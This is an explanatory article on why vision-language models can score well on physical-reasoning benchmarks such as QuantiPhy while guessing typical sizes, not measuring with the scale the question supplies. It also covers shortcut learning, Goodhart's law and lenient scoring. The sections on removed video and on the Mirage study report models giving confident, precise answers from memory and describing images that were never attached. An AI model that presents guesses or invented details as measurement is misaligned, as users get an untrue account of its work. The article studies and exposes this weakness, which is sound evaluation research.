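# How models can score well on physical reasoning benchmarks while ignoring the scale of their inputs

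## Why a physical question needs a scale, and what a benchmark score is meant to show

Physical reasoning benchmarks test how well an AI system understands objects and their motion. The questions in older benchmarks mostly require a choice or a description, such as whether a stack of blocks will fall. Some recent benchmarks require a number in physical units, such as an object's width, speed or acceleration. The systems tested are usually vision-language models, which take images or video together with text and answer in text. A high score is meant to show that the model measured the objects in the video, but a model can also get one by guessing well.

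QuantiPhy, a benchmark that Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *QUANTIPHY*, includes a video of a yellow car driving across the frame. The question gives the car's length as 5.67 m and asks for its width. On screen the car is 135 pixels long and 58 pixels wide, so its width is 58/135 × 5.67 = 2.44 m. OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.1 did this calculation and answered 2.436 m. The supplement to the conference version, *QUANTIPHY* (2026), gives the true width as 2.43 m. This was one of the model's better runs. The researchers put the same questions to it repeatedly and picked representative runs by hand; in some of the others it ignored key inputs.

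Without the 5.67 m, the question has no single answer. In the simplest model of a camera, an object of size S at distance Z covers f·S/Z pixels, where f is a constant of the lens and sensor. Doubling both S and Z leaves the pixel count unchanged, so a toy car close to the lens and a real car across the street can cover the same 135 pixels. Motion doesn't distinguish them either, because a toy that moves proportionally more slowly traces the same path on the screen. Tan, Feng and colleagues (2026) state the general rule in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given*. If everything in the world, including any movement of the camera, is enlarged by the same factor, a single camera records the same video.

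A viewer can still recognise the object. Anyone who knows how wide cars usually are can estimate a car's width before measuring anything. A model gets such expectations from its training data, and together they are its learned prior.

The supplied reference, here the car's length, makes such expectations unnecessary. Dividing it by the same length in pixels gives a scale factor, which Li and colleagues write as γ:

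γ = 5.67 m ÷ 135 pixels = 0.042 m per pixel

Sizes, speeds and accelerations at that distance from the camera all convert with the same factor:

size in m = γ × size in pixels
speed in m/s = γ × speed in pixels/s
acceleration in m/s² = γ × acceleration in pixels/s²

One factor is enough because the frame rate gives the time in seconds, so metres are the only unit missing. The car's true speed two seconds into the clip is 5.07 m/s, which at this scale is about 121 pixels per second. One can calculate an acceleration from an object's pixel positions x₁, x₂ and x₃ at three moments spaced dt apart, by multiplying (x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁)/dt² by γ. The reference need not be a length. If the question had supplied the speed, dividing 5.07 by 121 would have given the same 0.042, which could then be used to calculate the length and width.

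Tan and colleagues write the correct answer as y = ρR, where ρ is the reference supplied in the text and R is the answer in units of that reference, which comes from the video. For the car's width, R is 58/135, or 0.43. If ρ grows tenfold, the correct answer does too, and rescaling tests check whether a model's answer changes by the same factor.

The conversion depends on depth because γ equals Z/f in the camera model above, so each pixel covers twice as many metres on an object twice as far away. A question about objects at different depths therefore has to give their distances as well. In one QuantiPhy item, the reference is gravity, 9.8 m/s², for a ball 13.8 m from the camera, and the question asks for the acceleration of an orange car about 10 m away. The metres per pixel calculated from the ball must be reduced by roughly a quarter for the car.

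### What QuantiPhy contains

Researchers at Stanford University and the company UST released QuantiPhy in December 2025 and published it at CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference. Each item pairs a video clip, typically two or three seconds long, with one reference measurement stated in text and a question that specifies the quantity, the unit and, for motion, the moment or interval. A typical item gives the diameter of billiard balls as 57.4 mm and asks for the velocity of the orange ball at 1.00 s in cm/s. The model must reply with a number and a unit. The camera never moves, and every clip shows at least one roughly rigid object that travels rather than only spinning.

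Each question is either static or dynamic and either 2D or 3D, which gives four categories. A question is static if the reference is a size and dynamic if it is a speed or an acceleration. It is 2D if all the relevant objects stay at one distance from the camera, and 3D otherwise. The overall score is the plain average of the four category scores.

The paper reports 569 videos and 3,355 questions. The largest group, 300 videos, consists of simulations made in the 3D program Blender, where a script reads off the exact sizes and speeds. The team recorded another 112 videos itself, using several cameras and depth sensors to take the measurements. For 72 internet clips, annotators measured pixels by hand and set the scale from an object of known size, such as a coin. For the remaining 85, the team cut objects out of existing footage and placed them on plain backgrounds. The scenes range from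 blood cells to galaxies. The conference supplement repeats the figure of 569 videos above a table that adds up to 560, and the page for a later competition, QuantiPhy (2026), lists 568 videos and 3,289 questions. Scores from different releases may therefore be based on slightly different sets of questions.

*QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) scores models by mean relative accuracy (MRA), the share of a fixed set of relative-error tolerances that an answer meets, averaged over questions. At release, ChatGPT-5.1 led the models with 53.1, and human participants averaged 55.6. The model is therefore close to people at measuring from video only if its score reflects measurement rather than memory. Open-ended numerical answers are harder to get right by luck than multiple-choice ones, but someone who knows the usual width of a car can still give a number without looking. The project's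 website thus goes too far in claiming that the open-ended format prevents strategies that rely on memory. The group's own experiments also suggest that it does not, and co-first author Puyin Li calls the models "very successful guessers" in *AI Can’t Do Physics Well* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

### Shortcuts

Machine learning researchers call this problem shortcut learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, such as those in the real world. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network did very well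 on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy dropped to chance when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned to classify them by position. A rule that counted white pixels would also have passed the first test, since the moons were smaller. Testing on more pictures with the same arrangement could not have shown which rule the network was using.

One rule for finding the car's width is to measure and rescale, and another is to recall how wide cars are. Both give nearly the same answer as long as the cars in the test have ordinary widths. QuantiPhy took sizes, speeds and accelerations from real-world figures found online and kept to real scale wherever possible, so its simulated objects mostly have ordinary dimensions. Rare exceptions include a cup and an ice cube that were enlarged tenfold so that the fall would last more than a single frame. Realism is a sensible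 aim for a benchmark about the physical world, but it also removes most of the cases in which the two rules would disagree.

The analogy with stars and moons is not exact, because Geirhos and colleagues describe a network trained and tested on examples from one collection, whereas general-purpose models are trained on material other than QuantiPhy. But that material contains many ordinary cars, which is enough for the shortcut to work.

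Earlier physical reasoning benchmarks had a similar weakness. In *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI*, Melnik, Schiewer and colleagues (2023) surveyed sixteen of them and sorted physical properties by how they can be observed. Size is visible in one frame, velocity only over time, and mass only when objects interact. Yet in many of the benchmarks that involve mass, it correlates with size, so a system can infer it from a single image. By the survey's classification, only two of the sixteen contain properties that require watching objects interact.

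### Goodhart's law

A shortcut belongs to a particular model, whereas Goodhart's law describes what happens to a score when people start to use it to guide decisions. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary management that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it to control what happens. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) starts from the popular version of the law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

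Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms, writing G for the goal and M for the measure that stands in for it:

- **Regressional:** M is G plus noise, so whoever picks the highest M also picks favourable noise.
- **Extremal:** selection on M leads into a region where the old relation between M and G no longer holds.
- **Causal:** the person in charge intervenes in a way that breaks the link between M and G, for example a teacher who alters grades.
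- **Adversarial:** other people with aims of their own break the link. In a well-known and possibly untrue story, officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

Here G is the ability to measure with the supplied scale, and M is the benchmark score. The regressional variant applies to any imperfect test, so the top scores on any leaderboard are partly due to luck. The extremal variant is more relevant to this case, particularly the form that Manheim and Garrabrant call a change in regime. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits. Similarly, a score from ordinary-sized objects may track the ability to measure only while the inputs are typical. The analogy is imperfect because their change occurs at extreme values of M, whereas here it depends on the inputs. Even a middling score can therefore stop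 reflecting a model's ability when the question is about a miniature car.

When people optimise for the score, the causal and adversarial variants also come into play. In 2026 the QuantiPhy team ran a competition at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. On its website the organisers ask whether models are measuring or merely guessing, but they ranked entries in both tracks by MRA on the original test set, where the references have their true values. They kept the test answers hidden and checked the winning entries against the rules. Those precautions make it hard to copy answers, but a team could still tune a model towards the magnitudes that tend to score well, which would raise M and leave G unchanged. Manheim and Garrabrant would class this as adversarial if a competitor did it to improve its rank, and as causal if the benchmark's own makers did it. The ranking would not show whether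 any entrant had done this, and nothing here is evidence that one did.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how often large gaps between measure and goal occur, and that the law is more likely to hold when the distribution of gaps has a long tail. In physical reasoning, harm would mean that training reinforces typical magnitudes until the model uses the number it is given less than it did before.

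### Pixels, the supplied number and the physical law

To compute 2.44 m, a model needs the two pixel measurements, the number in the question and the rule that connects them. It can ignore any of these and still use the others, and a single score does not show which it ignored.

Two variations on the yellow car show the difference. In one, Li and colleagues removed the video and kept the text. With no pixels to measure, ChatGPT-5.1 could only guess, and it answered 1.8 m, a plausible width for a car but too small for this one. In the other, they restored the video and changed the length to 5,670 m, a thousand times the true value, which makes the correct width 2,430 m. The model wrote that the length seemed unusually large, used a typical ratio of width to length, and answered 2,268 m. That is exactly 0.4 × 5,670, so the model used the supplied length but replaced the ratio on the screen,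 0.43, with a remembered ratio of 0.4. This supports Li and colleagues' conclusion that the model effectively abandoned the video, but not their conclusion that it also abandoned the supplied number.

A model that neglects the supplied number, by contrast, gives nearly the same answer when that number changes. When Tan and colleagues made one reference twenty times larger, a small model with three billion parameters gave an answer 0.98 times its original one.

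A third possible explanation for wrong answers is that the models lack the relevant physics, which Tan and colleagues tested separately with simulated scenes. In one kind of scene, a block slides to rest over a distance of v²/(2μg), where v is the starting speed, μ the friction coefficient and g gravity. Doubling the speed quadruples the distance, and changing the mass has no effect. The researchers stated all the parameters, changed one, and asked by what factor the outcome would change, which requires no units or measurement. Where the outcome should change, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash gave the correct factor on 86% of items and the open-weight model Qwen3-VL-8B on 84%. Both models answered correctly on all 87 items where the outcome should stay the same. But when asked for the outcome in metres from the video, they usually changed their answers even when the correct answer stayed the same.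 The models could use the law to predict a factor but did not apply it when the answer had to be a length. For these two models and simple rigid-body scenes, ignorance of the formulas is therefore an unlikely cause of the wrong answers.

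## How tolerant scoring gives credit to typical guesses

Nobody can measure a car on a screen exactly, so a benchmark with numerical answers has to accept small errors. The more error it accepts, the more credit a guess can earn. QuantiPhy's metric, MRA, comes from *Thinking in Space*, in which Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) presented VSI-Bench, a set of over 5,000 questions about videos of indoor scenes. They scored answers at ten error cut-offs and averaged the results, because exact matching would have scored a near miss the same as a wild answer, and a single cut-off would have shown only whether an answer was within one margin of error.

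For an answer ŷ and a true value y, the score on one question is:

relative error e = |ŷ − y| ÷ |y|
score = (number of tolerances t for which e < t) ÷ 10

MRA is the average over questions, usually multiplied by 100. Papers define the tolerances through "confidence thresholds" θ, with t = 1 − θ, so a threshold of 0.95 allows an error of up to 5%.

### Two sets of thresholds

QuantiPhy's documents contain two versions of the metric. In the main text, Li and colleagues use thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, plus 0.95, which means tolerances from 90% down to 5%. Their supplement has thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, as in VSI-Bench, so the widest tolerance is 50%. The difference shows up when one scores ChatGPT-5.1's answers about the yellow car by hand:

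| Question | True value | Answer | Relative error | Looser set | Stricter set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 2.43 m | 2.436 m | 0.002 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Width, supplied length × 1,000 | 2,430 m | 2,268 m | 0.067 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Width, no video | 2.43 m | 1.8 m | 0.26 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Speed, no video | 5.07 m/s | 12 m/s | 1.37 | 0 | 0 |
| Speed, supplied length × 1,000 | 5,070 m/s | 9,655 m/s | 0.904 | 0 | 0 |

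The two sets give different scores only for the 1.8 m answer. Li and colleagues report a score of about 0.7 for it, so they evidently used the looser set, even though this example appears in the same supplement as the stricter formula. The QuantiPhy competition also used the looser set.

Other benchmarks also vary how they calculate MRA, so scores from different papers are not necessarily comparable. *RSLiveBench-UAV* (2026), a test on aerial images, uses the stricter tolerances but also accepts an error exactly equal to the tolerance. *SpatialEvo* (2026) spaces eleven thresholds over the same range instead of ten.

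Relative error is also larger for an overestimate than for an underestimate by the same factor. Half the true value is an error of 0.5, which scores 0.4 under the looser set, while double the true value is an error of 1 and scores zero. Under that set, an answer just over a tenth of the true value still scores 0.1, but an answer scores zero once it reaches 1.9 times the true value. The stricter set gives zero to both half and double.

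Very small true values cause a separate problem, because the formula divides by them. In *From Indoor to Open World*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask for the speeds and displacements of objects that may hardly move. They set a small floor and give full marks if both the true value and the answer are below it. If only the true value is below it, they divide by the floor instead.

### What one constant guess earns

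Suppose a model answers every question of one kind, such as the width of a car, with the median m of the true values. Suppose also that the true values are log-normal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each true value is then y = m·exp(σZ), where Z is a standard normal variable.

The guess m passes at tolerance t if |m − y| < t·y, which is the same as m/(1 + t) < y < m/(1 − t). Dividing by m and taking logarithms gives −ln(1 + t) < σZ < −ln(1 − t). With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the probability of passing is

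P(t) = Φ(ln(1 + t)/σ) − Φ(ln(1 − t)/σ)

and the expected score is the mean of P(t) over the ten tolerances. With σ = 0.3, for example, the guess passes the 90% tolerance 98% of the time, the 30% tolerance 69% of the time and the 5% tolerance 13% of the time. The table gives the expected MRA for four values of σ.

| σ | About two thirds of true values lie within this factor of the median | Looser set | Stricter set |
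|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 96.4 | 96.3 |
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 71.7 | 59.4 |
| 0.6 | 1.82 | 52.0 | 35.5 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 37.5 | 22.4 |

These figures are calculated, not measured, and the values of σ are illustrations rather than estimates for QuantiPhy. Guessing the same number for every question in the benchmark would score close to zero, because the scenes differ so widely in scale. But a model that recognizes objects can make a different guess for each kind, so σ describes only the variation within one kind. Adults' heights vary by roughly 5%, as in the first row. One of QuantiPhy's sample questions asks for the height of a person who is 170 cm tall. The small model MiniCPM-V 4.5 answered "maybe" around 170 cm, which earns full marks.

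The same formula applies if the model multiplies the supplied reference by a typical ratio, as ChatGPT-5.1 did for the width of the enlarged car. σ is then the spread of the ratio, which can be smaller than the spread of the sizes.

The score in the third row is close to ChatGPT-5.1's 53.1 on QuantiPhy and to the human average of 55.6. Guessing could therefore produce a score in the fifties whenever most true values lie within a factor of two of the expected ones, though this doesn't show that the model or the humans were guessing.

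With σ = 1 and the looser set, a guesser could exploit the asymmetry by answering about three quarters of the median, which would earn roughly 39 instead of 37.5. A symmetric measure removes this advantage. The benchmark in *Reasoning Paths with Reference Objects Elicit Quantitative Spatial Reasoning* (2024) divides the larger of the answer and the true value by the smaller, so half and double the true value count the same. Its main score counts ratios up to 2 as correct. By the same log-normal calculation, a constant guess would still pass 98% of the time at σ = 0.3 and 51% at σ = 1. The cut-off of 1.25 in *SpatialMem* (2026) would lower those figures to 54% and 18%, and would reject the 1.8 m answer, which is off by a factor of 1.35.

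Another option is to score answers by their correlation with the true values. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), which includes questions about distances on beetles, points out that a model giving one average size for every beetle gets a correlation of zero. This scoring works within one kind of object, but if a test pools balls, cars and ships, a model that knows their usual sizes will get a high correlation without measuring anything.

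### Should the baseline be zero?

If a constant guess earns 37.5, one could subtract that from every model's score. *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark on industrial machines, makes a similar correction. It sets the margin for numerical answers so that random guessing scores the same as on a question with four options, and converts each score s into (s − E)/(1 − E), where E is the score expected by chance. Random guessing then scores 0 and a perfect answer scores 1.

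Wu and colleagues reject any such baseline for open numerical answers and set theirs to zero. They argue that someone who knows nothing about the data could answer anything from centimetres to hundreds of metres, and that a baseline built from the most frequent answers, like the one in VSI-Bench, uses information from the answer key. *Seeking in Space* (2026) takes a middle approach and uses the expected MRA of a random guess between 0.52 and 5.46 m, the smallest and largest true distances in the test.

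Wu and colleagues are right about a guesser who knows nothing, but a vision-language model can use its learned prior to choose a sensible magnitude without seeing the answer key. A baseline of zero therefore counts the model's general knowledge as measurement. Choosing another baseline is difficult because the result depends heavily on an assumed σ. ChatGPT-5.1's score of 53.1 would become 25 out of 100 with E at 37.5 and 2 with E at 52.0, so subtracting a calculated baseline can't replace an experiment in which the model has to answer without the video.

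The choice can also change which questions look hard. In *Geometric Parrots* (2026), always giving the most frequent answer scores 27.5% on the fourth question of a series and 41.4% on the fifth, which the designers meant to be harder. Every model's raw accuracy was higher on the fifth question than on the fourth, and the fifth looked harder only in the corrected scores.

### How much tolerance measurement needs

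Li and colleagues give good reasons for allowing some error. A person's height depends on whether one includes hair and shoes, and a cup's diameter on whether one measures the inner or the outer rim. Fast objects blur, a limited frame rate makes speeds imprecise, and the reference object may not be fully visible. If the score were an average of raw errors instead, a few enormous errors could dominate it.

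The answer key can be imprecise too. Wu and colleagues checked their automatically produced maps against manual on-site measurements, and objects were out of place by an average of 0.68 m in a shopping mall and 0.79 m on a campus. For two objects five metres apart, an error of 0.7 m is 14% of the distance, so a tolerance of 5% alone would have made little sense. QuantiPhy needs less tolerance because more than half of its videos are simulations with exact values, although blur and ambiguous edges still limit what a model can measure in them.

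Ambiguity about what to measure doesn't require a tolerance of 90%. Shoes add perhaps 2% to a person's height, and including the wall of a cup might change its diameter by 5 or 10%. *SQuID* (2026), a benchmark on satellite images, bases its tolerances on how much human annotators disagree. Annotators typically deviated from the median answer by 1.7 percentage points on questions about percentages of an area, and by 19% of the count on counting questions. The benchmark had no such data for areas in hectares, so it allowed 2.25% as a rule of thumb. Disagreement evidently depends on the task, which is a reason to measure it rather than use one wide tolerance for everything.

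Wide tolerances mainly help the constant guess. With σ = 0.3, the guess earns more than half of its points under the looser set from the four tolerances between 60% and 90%. A model that measures with an error between 5% and 10% scores 90 under either set, so switching to the stricter set widens its lead over the guess from 18 points to 31.

The looser set's one advantage is that it distinguishes an answer that is 60% too large from one that is ten times too large, which is useful when most models are poor. But for objects that hardly vary, changing the tolerances makes almost no difference. At σ = 0.05, the guess scores 96 under both sets, higher than the model that measures with an error of 5 to 10%.

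### Comparison with multiple choice

Li and colleagues chose numerical answers partly because multiple choice ignores the size of an error. If a car is 3 m long, multiple choice treats 3.1 m and 31 m as equally wrong. MRA reflects the difference better, giving full marks to 3.1 m and none to 31 m.

Multiple choice makes guessing easier if the options are far apart. Suppose the options for the yellow car's width were 0.3 m, 2.43 m, 12 m and 31 m. Anyone who knows roughly how wide cars are could pick the right one without the video, and would get full marks rather than the 0.7 that 1.8 m gets under MRA. If the options were 1.8 m, 2.1 m, 2.43 m and 2.8 m, guessing a car's usual width would lead to a wrong one. VSI-Bench also includes options for its numerical questions. According to the supplement to *Thinking in Space* (Yang, 2025), all options lie between a lower and an upper multiple of the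 true value, and the team redrew any that were too close together. This excludes absurd options, but how much it hinders guessing depends on how narrow the range is.

*DeepTumorVQA* (2026), a benchmark on CT scans, scored the same answers to 2,169 measurement questions both by multiple choice and by whether the chosen value was within a set tolerance of the correct one. Three of the models scored 76.6%, 70.6% and 67.0% by multiple choice, about three points more with a 5% tolerance, and 98.8%, 99.7% and 100.0% with a 50% tolerance. The paper reports that the ranking stays the same at every tolerance, but the order of these three models is reversed at 20% and 50%. With a tolerance that wide, almost any option counts as correct, and the score no longer shows which model measures best.

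### Missing answers

Some models reply without giving a number, and QuantiPhy's main text and supplement differ on how to score those questions. In both, Li and colleagues ask again, up to five times, until a reply contains a number. According to the main text, they then average only the questions with a valid answer. In the supplement's account of how scores are distributed, they count failed answers as zero. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions and averages 50 on those would score 50 under the first rule and 30 under the second.

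Leaving missing answers out of the score favours models that answer only easy questions. In *GS-QA* (2026), a benchmark of geographical questions, the system with the best score on one group of questions had attempted only a small share of them. The benchmark's designers still prefer missing answers to random ones, which is reasonable because counting a missing answer as zero rewards guessing. One QuantiPhy question gives a walking speed of 1.25 m/s and asks for the height of a woman, who is 1.71 m tall. The small model Phi-3-Mini replied that this could not be determined, which did not count as a valid answer. It would have earned full marks if it had guessed 1.65 m without looking. QuantiPhy's prompt asks for an estimate even if the model is unsure.

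Most of the newer benchmarks, including *RSLiveBench-UAV* and *From Sight to Foresight* (2026), count missing answers as zero. *SVQA-R1* (2025) and *ROAM-Bench* (2026) average errors over the valid answers and report the number of valid answers separately, so a reader can calculate either figure. *Seeking in Space* includes some unanswerable questions, so a model can earn credit for declining to answer. A random guesser that never declines scores 28.0 on the answerable questions and 26.2 overall.

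The score also depends on the parser, the program that reads the replies. QuantiPhy's parser removes units without converting them. When asked for the distance between two people in centimetres, the model LLaVA-13B replied 3.237 m. The true value is 325 cm, so the reply was within 0.4%, but the parser recorded 3.237, which made the error 99%. However, 3.237 m is the distance from the camera to the farther person, which was given in the question, so the model had not measured anything.

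Differences in evaluation procedure can change scores a great deal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 22.8 on QuantiPhy in the original evaluation, where Li and colleagues note that it often wrote long explanations although the prompt asked for only the number. Tan and colleagues let models reason before a marked final answer and counted any reply that broke off early as a failure. In their test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 50.2, while GPT-5.1 fell from 53.1 to 42.0. They also used 159 of the questions and only 16 frames per video, so we can't attribute the changes to the handling of replies alone.

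## Answering from what objects usually measure

Researchers can calculate how high guessing could score on a benchmark, but they have to test a particular model to find out how well it scores by guessing. They either withhold the evidence and check the model's score, or supply evidence that contradicts what it would otherwise guess and check its answer.

A model that has learned typical magnitudes can give a number without measuring anything. It can recall the usual value for the object, such as 1.8 m for the width of a car, or a constant, such as 9.8 m/s² for anything that falls. Neither method uses a length given in the question. If the question does give the car's length, the model can instead multiply it by the usual ratio of width to length.

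Answering from typical values works better for quantities that vary little. Cars are similar in width, but their speeds range from walking pace to motorway speed. Without the video, ChatGPT-5.1 earned partial credit for its guess at the yellow car's width but none for its guess at the speed. It guessed 12 m/s (43 km/h), which is normal in a city, but the car was moving at 18 km/h. Li and colleagues take the width result as a sign that much of the model's size estimation comes from memory even when it has the video. A larger test is needed to establish that, since this result covers only one car.

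### Removing the video

Li and colleagues removed the video from 161 of QuantiPhy's 2D questions and left the prompt unchanged, so the models still had the supplied reference and the description of the object. The table shows the MRA of ten models with and without the video.

| Model | With video | Without video | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 56.1 | 39.0 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.9 | 46.1 | −14.8 |
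| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.8 | 36.1 | −13.7 |
| Grok 4.1 | 47.5 | 44.3 | −3.2 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 34.2 | 50.8 | +16.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.4 | 16.6 | −8.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50.1 | 37.2 | −12.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.5 | 24.9 | −15.6 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 40.0 | 20.1 | −19.9 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.1 | 10.3 | −0.8 |

Three more open-weight models, which go by different names in the paper and on the project's website, lost 17.7, 6.7 and 7.6 points.

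Li and colleagues write that most models showed only "modest differences" between the two conditions. That is true of Grok 4.1 and Phi-3 Mini. But the median loss among the thirteen models is 12.9 points, and the strong systems the paper names as examples, ChatGPT-5.1, the two Gemini models and Qwen3-VL-32B, lost between 12.9 and 17.1. Removing the video lowered ChatGPT-5.1's score by more than switching to Qwen3-VL-8B would have. If the differences on individual questions have a standard deviation of about 40 points, the average over 161 questions has a standard error of about 3, so chance could explain Grok's loss but could hardly explain a loss of 13 points.

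The scores without video are high. ChatGPT-5.1 scored 39.0 without the video, nearly as much as Qwen3-VL-8B scored with it. The median model kept about three quarters of its score when the video was removed.

ChatGPT-5 is the exception, since it scored much higher without the video. Li and colleagues don't explain why. A video should not make a question harder, so something probably went wrong in the runs with video, and the supplement does mention unstable connections to some models. Whatever the cause, 34.2 is a poor estimate of what ChatGPT-5 could do with the video.

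A blind score of 39 doesn't mean that 39 of the 56 points came from guessing. Someone who measured every object perfectly would score 100 with the video and might also score 39 without it. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *NICE FACT*, offer a way to separate the two. They call an answer faithful if the model derived it from the necessary evidence and physical laws, and a plausible guess if the model bypassed them. With F for the share of faithful answers and G for the success rate of guesses on the rest,

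share of correct answers = F + (1 − F) × G

Treating MRA as a success rate and the blind score as G gives an F of 28% for ChatGPT-5.1, 27% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6% for Grok 4.1. These figures are rough, because a model that measured every object badly could get the same scores, and the formula assumes that faithful answers are always right. Still, a drop of 17 points is compatible with Li and colleagues' view of the models as guessers, because ChatGPT-5.1 may have measured in little more than a quarter of the questions.

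Lan and colleagues also tested six open-weight models on QuantiPhy's public data without removing anything. When they added random noise to the models' internal representation of the video, the scores fell. The models therefore do use the video, though the researchers judge their ability to use it to be weak.

### Recognizing an object without measuring it

Without the video, a model can't measure the object in pixels or see what kind of object it is. A model that sees a long pickup truck can recall a larger width than one that only reads "yellow car". Part of the 17 points could therefore come from better recall rather than measurement.

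Separating the two requires changing parts of the picture. *Ill-Posed by Design* (Meivar, Perek and colleagues, 2026) did this with single photographs. Its benchmark, Metric VQA, has 10,813 questions about the height, width or depth of an object in centimetres. Of these, 10,482 use frames from Objectron, a Google collection of videos of nine kinds of everyday object, including chairs, cups and shoes. The other 331 use 70 photographs of cluttered places such as kitchens and desks, where the researchers measured about 99 different objects with a tape measure. An answer counts as correct if it is within 10% of the true value.

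Unlike QuantiPhy, the benchmark supplies no reference, so the picture doesn't determine the answer. Meivar and colleagues chose such a task deliberately, because when several clues are each enough to give the answer, removing one may not change the model's answer even if the model was using it. A change in the answer is more informative when no clue is enough.

The study tested twelve open-weight models with 3 to 397 billion parameters and separated six kinds of evidence. The table gives the results on the cluttered photographs, in percentage points of accuracy.

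| Evidence | Change to the input | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Typical size of the named object | No image at all | The two best models fell from 30.8% to 24.8% and 20.8% |
| The object's own pixels | Only the object visible, compared with a random patch of equal area | Helped 6 of 12 models, by up to 15.7 points |
| The object's identity | A different object from the same photograph shown in its place | Hurt 8 of 12, by up to 20.3 points |
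| Nearby surroundings | A ring of 50 pixels around the object added | Helped 5 of 12, by up to 6.7 points |
| Size in the image | Object enlarged by 1.4 or shrunk by 0.6 | Median answer unchanged by enlarging in all 12; two models gave clearly smaller answers after shrinking |
| Perspective of the scene | Straight lines bent outward or inward | Hurt 1 of 12 in both directions |

The identity of the object in the picture affected accuracy most. When a question was about a microwave and the picture showed only a mug, accuracy collapsed, so most of the models were using the picture as well as the words, but largely to identify the object. Qwen3-VL-235B even scored slightly higher with the object alone on a grey background (33.0%) than with the whole scene (30.7%), although the scene contained other objects that could have indicated its size.

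The six models that used the object's pixels include Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which had the lowest accuracy of any model on these photographs, so Meivar and colleagues are not quite right to describe the six as the stronger half.

When an object is enlarged in the image with nothing else in view, a model is right not to change its answer, because the camera may just have been closer. In QuantiPhy, by contrast, the ratio of two pixel lengths determines the answer once the reference is known. The perspective test is mild, since a slightly bent photograph still shows roughly which objects are near and far. Showing that the models ignore perspective altogether would take a stronger intervention.

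#### The text-only comparison

Meivar and colleagues also asked ChatGPT 5.5 the questions without any image. On the cluttered photographs it got 36.9% right, more than any of the twelve models did with the image. The two best, Qwen3-VL-235B and Qwen3.5-397B, both got 30.8%, and a person estimating from the photographs got 39.3%. Under the log-normal model used above for constant guesses, a guesser would get 36.9% right within a 10% tolerance if objects that fit the same description varied by about 21%. Such a guesser would need only a good idea of how large household objects are.

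ChatGPT 5.5 beat the vision models by about 20 questions out of 331. Because these are different models, ChatGPT 5.5 may simply know more about object sizes. Both of the best vision models lost accuracy when their images were removed, so the images helped them. On Objectron, the same two models beat ChatGPT 5.5, scoring 38.9% and 43.6% against its 32.4%. The comparison shows how well a model can do on an apparently visual task by using typical sizes, but it doesn't show that images are useless.

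The way the image is withheld also affects accuracy. Qwen3.5-397B scored 30.3% on Objectron with no image and 1.2% with a plain grey one. Anyone using only the grey image would have concluded that the model had almost no knowledge of typical sizes.

#### What fine-tuning did not teach

Better training might teach models to measure objects instead of recalling their usual sizes. To check, Meivar and colleagues trained three of the smaller models on the Objectron questions with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model, and then tested them on the cluttered photographs. Accuracy rose by 11.6 points for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 9.9 for LLaVA-v1.6 and 2.1 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

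After training, the researchers repeated all the changes to the pictures. LLaVA-v1.6 had previously scored slightly better without the image than with it. It now scored 7.9 points higher with the image, because it used the object's identity and surroundings. Qwen2.5-VL-3B became more sensitive to identity, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B mainly became better at using typical sizes when the picture was poor. None of the three began to use perspective or the object's size in the image. A benchmark score would have shown only the improvement, which a reader could easily have mistaken for progress in measuring.

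### Benchmarks that models can answer without images

Models also score well without images on questions that aren't about size. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six well-known image and video benchmarks, three of them medical. They sent the questions without the images and didn't mention that anything was missing. The models kept 70 to 80% of their normal accuracy on average, with a range of 60 to 99% across benchmarks.

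Those percentages include lucky guesses, because most of the questions are multiple choice. On MMMU-Pro, a set of academic questions with four options, GPT-5.1 got 48% without images and 76% with them, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. Random choice would give 25%, and after subtracting that from both scores, it kept 45%. That is still a lot for a benchmark whose designers had already tried to filter out questions that text-only models can answer. QuantiPhy requires numerical answers, so models can't get 25% by choosing at random, which makes its median of three quarters more striking than the similar figure here.

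The models seldom pointed out that the image was missing. On 200 questions written to test this, they confidently described details of nonexistent images more than 60% of the time on average. When Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to estimate the size of a crowd in a photograph they had not attached, it reported exactly 98 people. They call such answers mirages. A precise number is therefore not evidence that a model measured or counted anything.

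#### Telling the model to guess

To find questions that need no image, researchers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without telling the model. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, when it wasn't told, it scored higher in 23 of 30 subjects, lower in five and the same in two.

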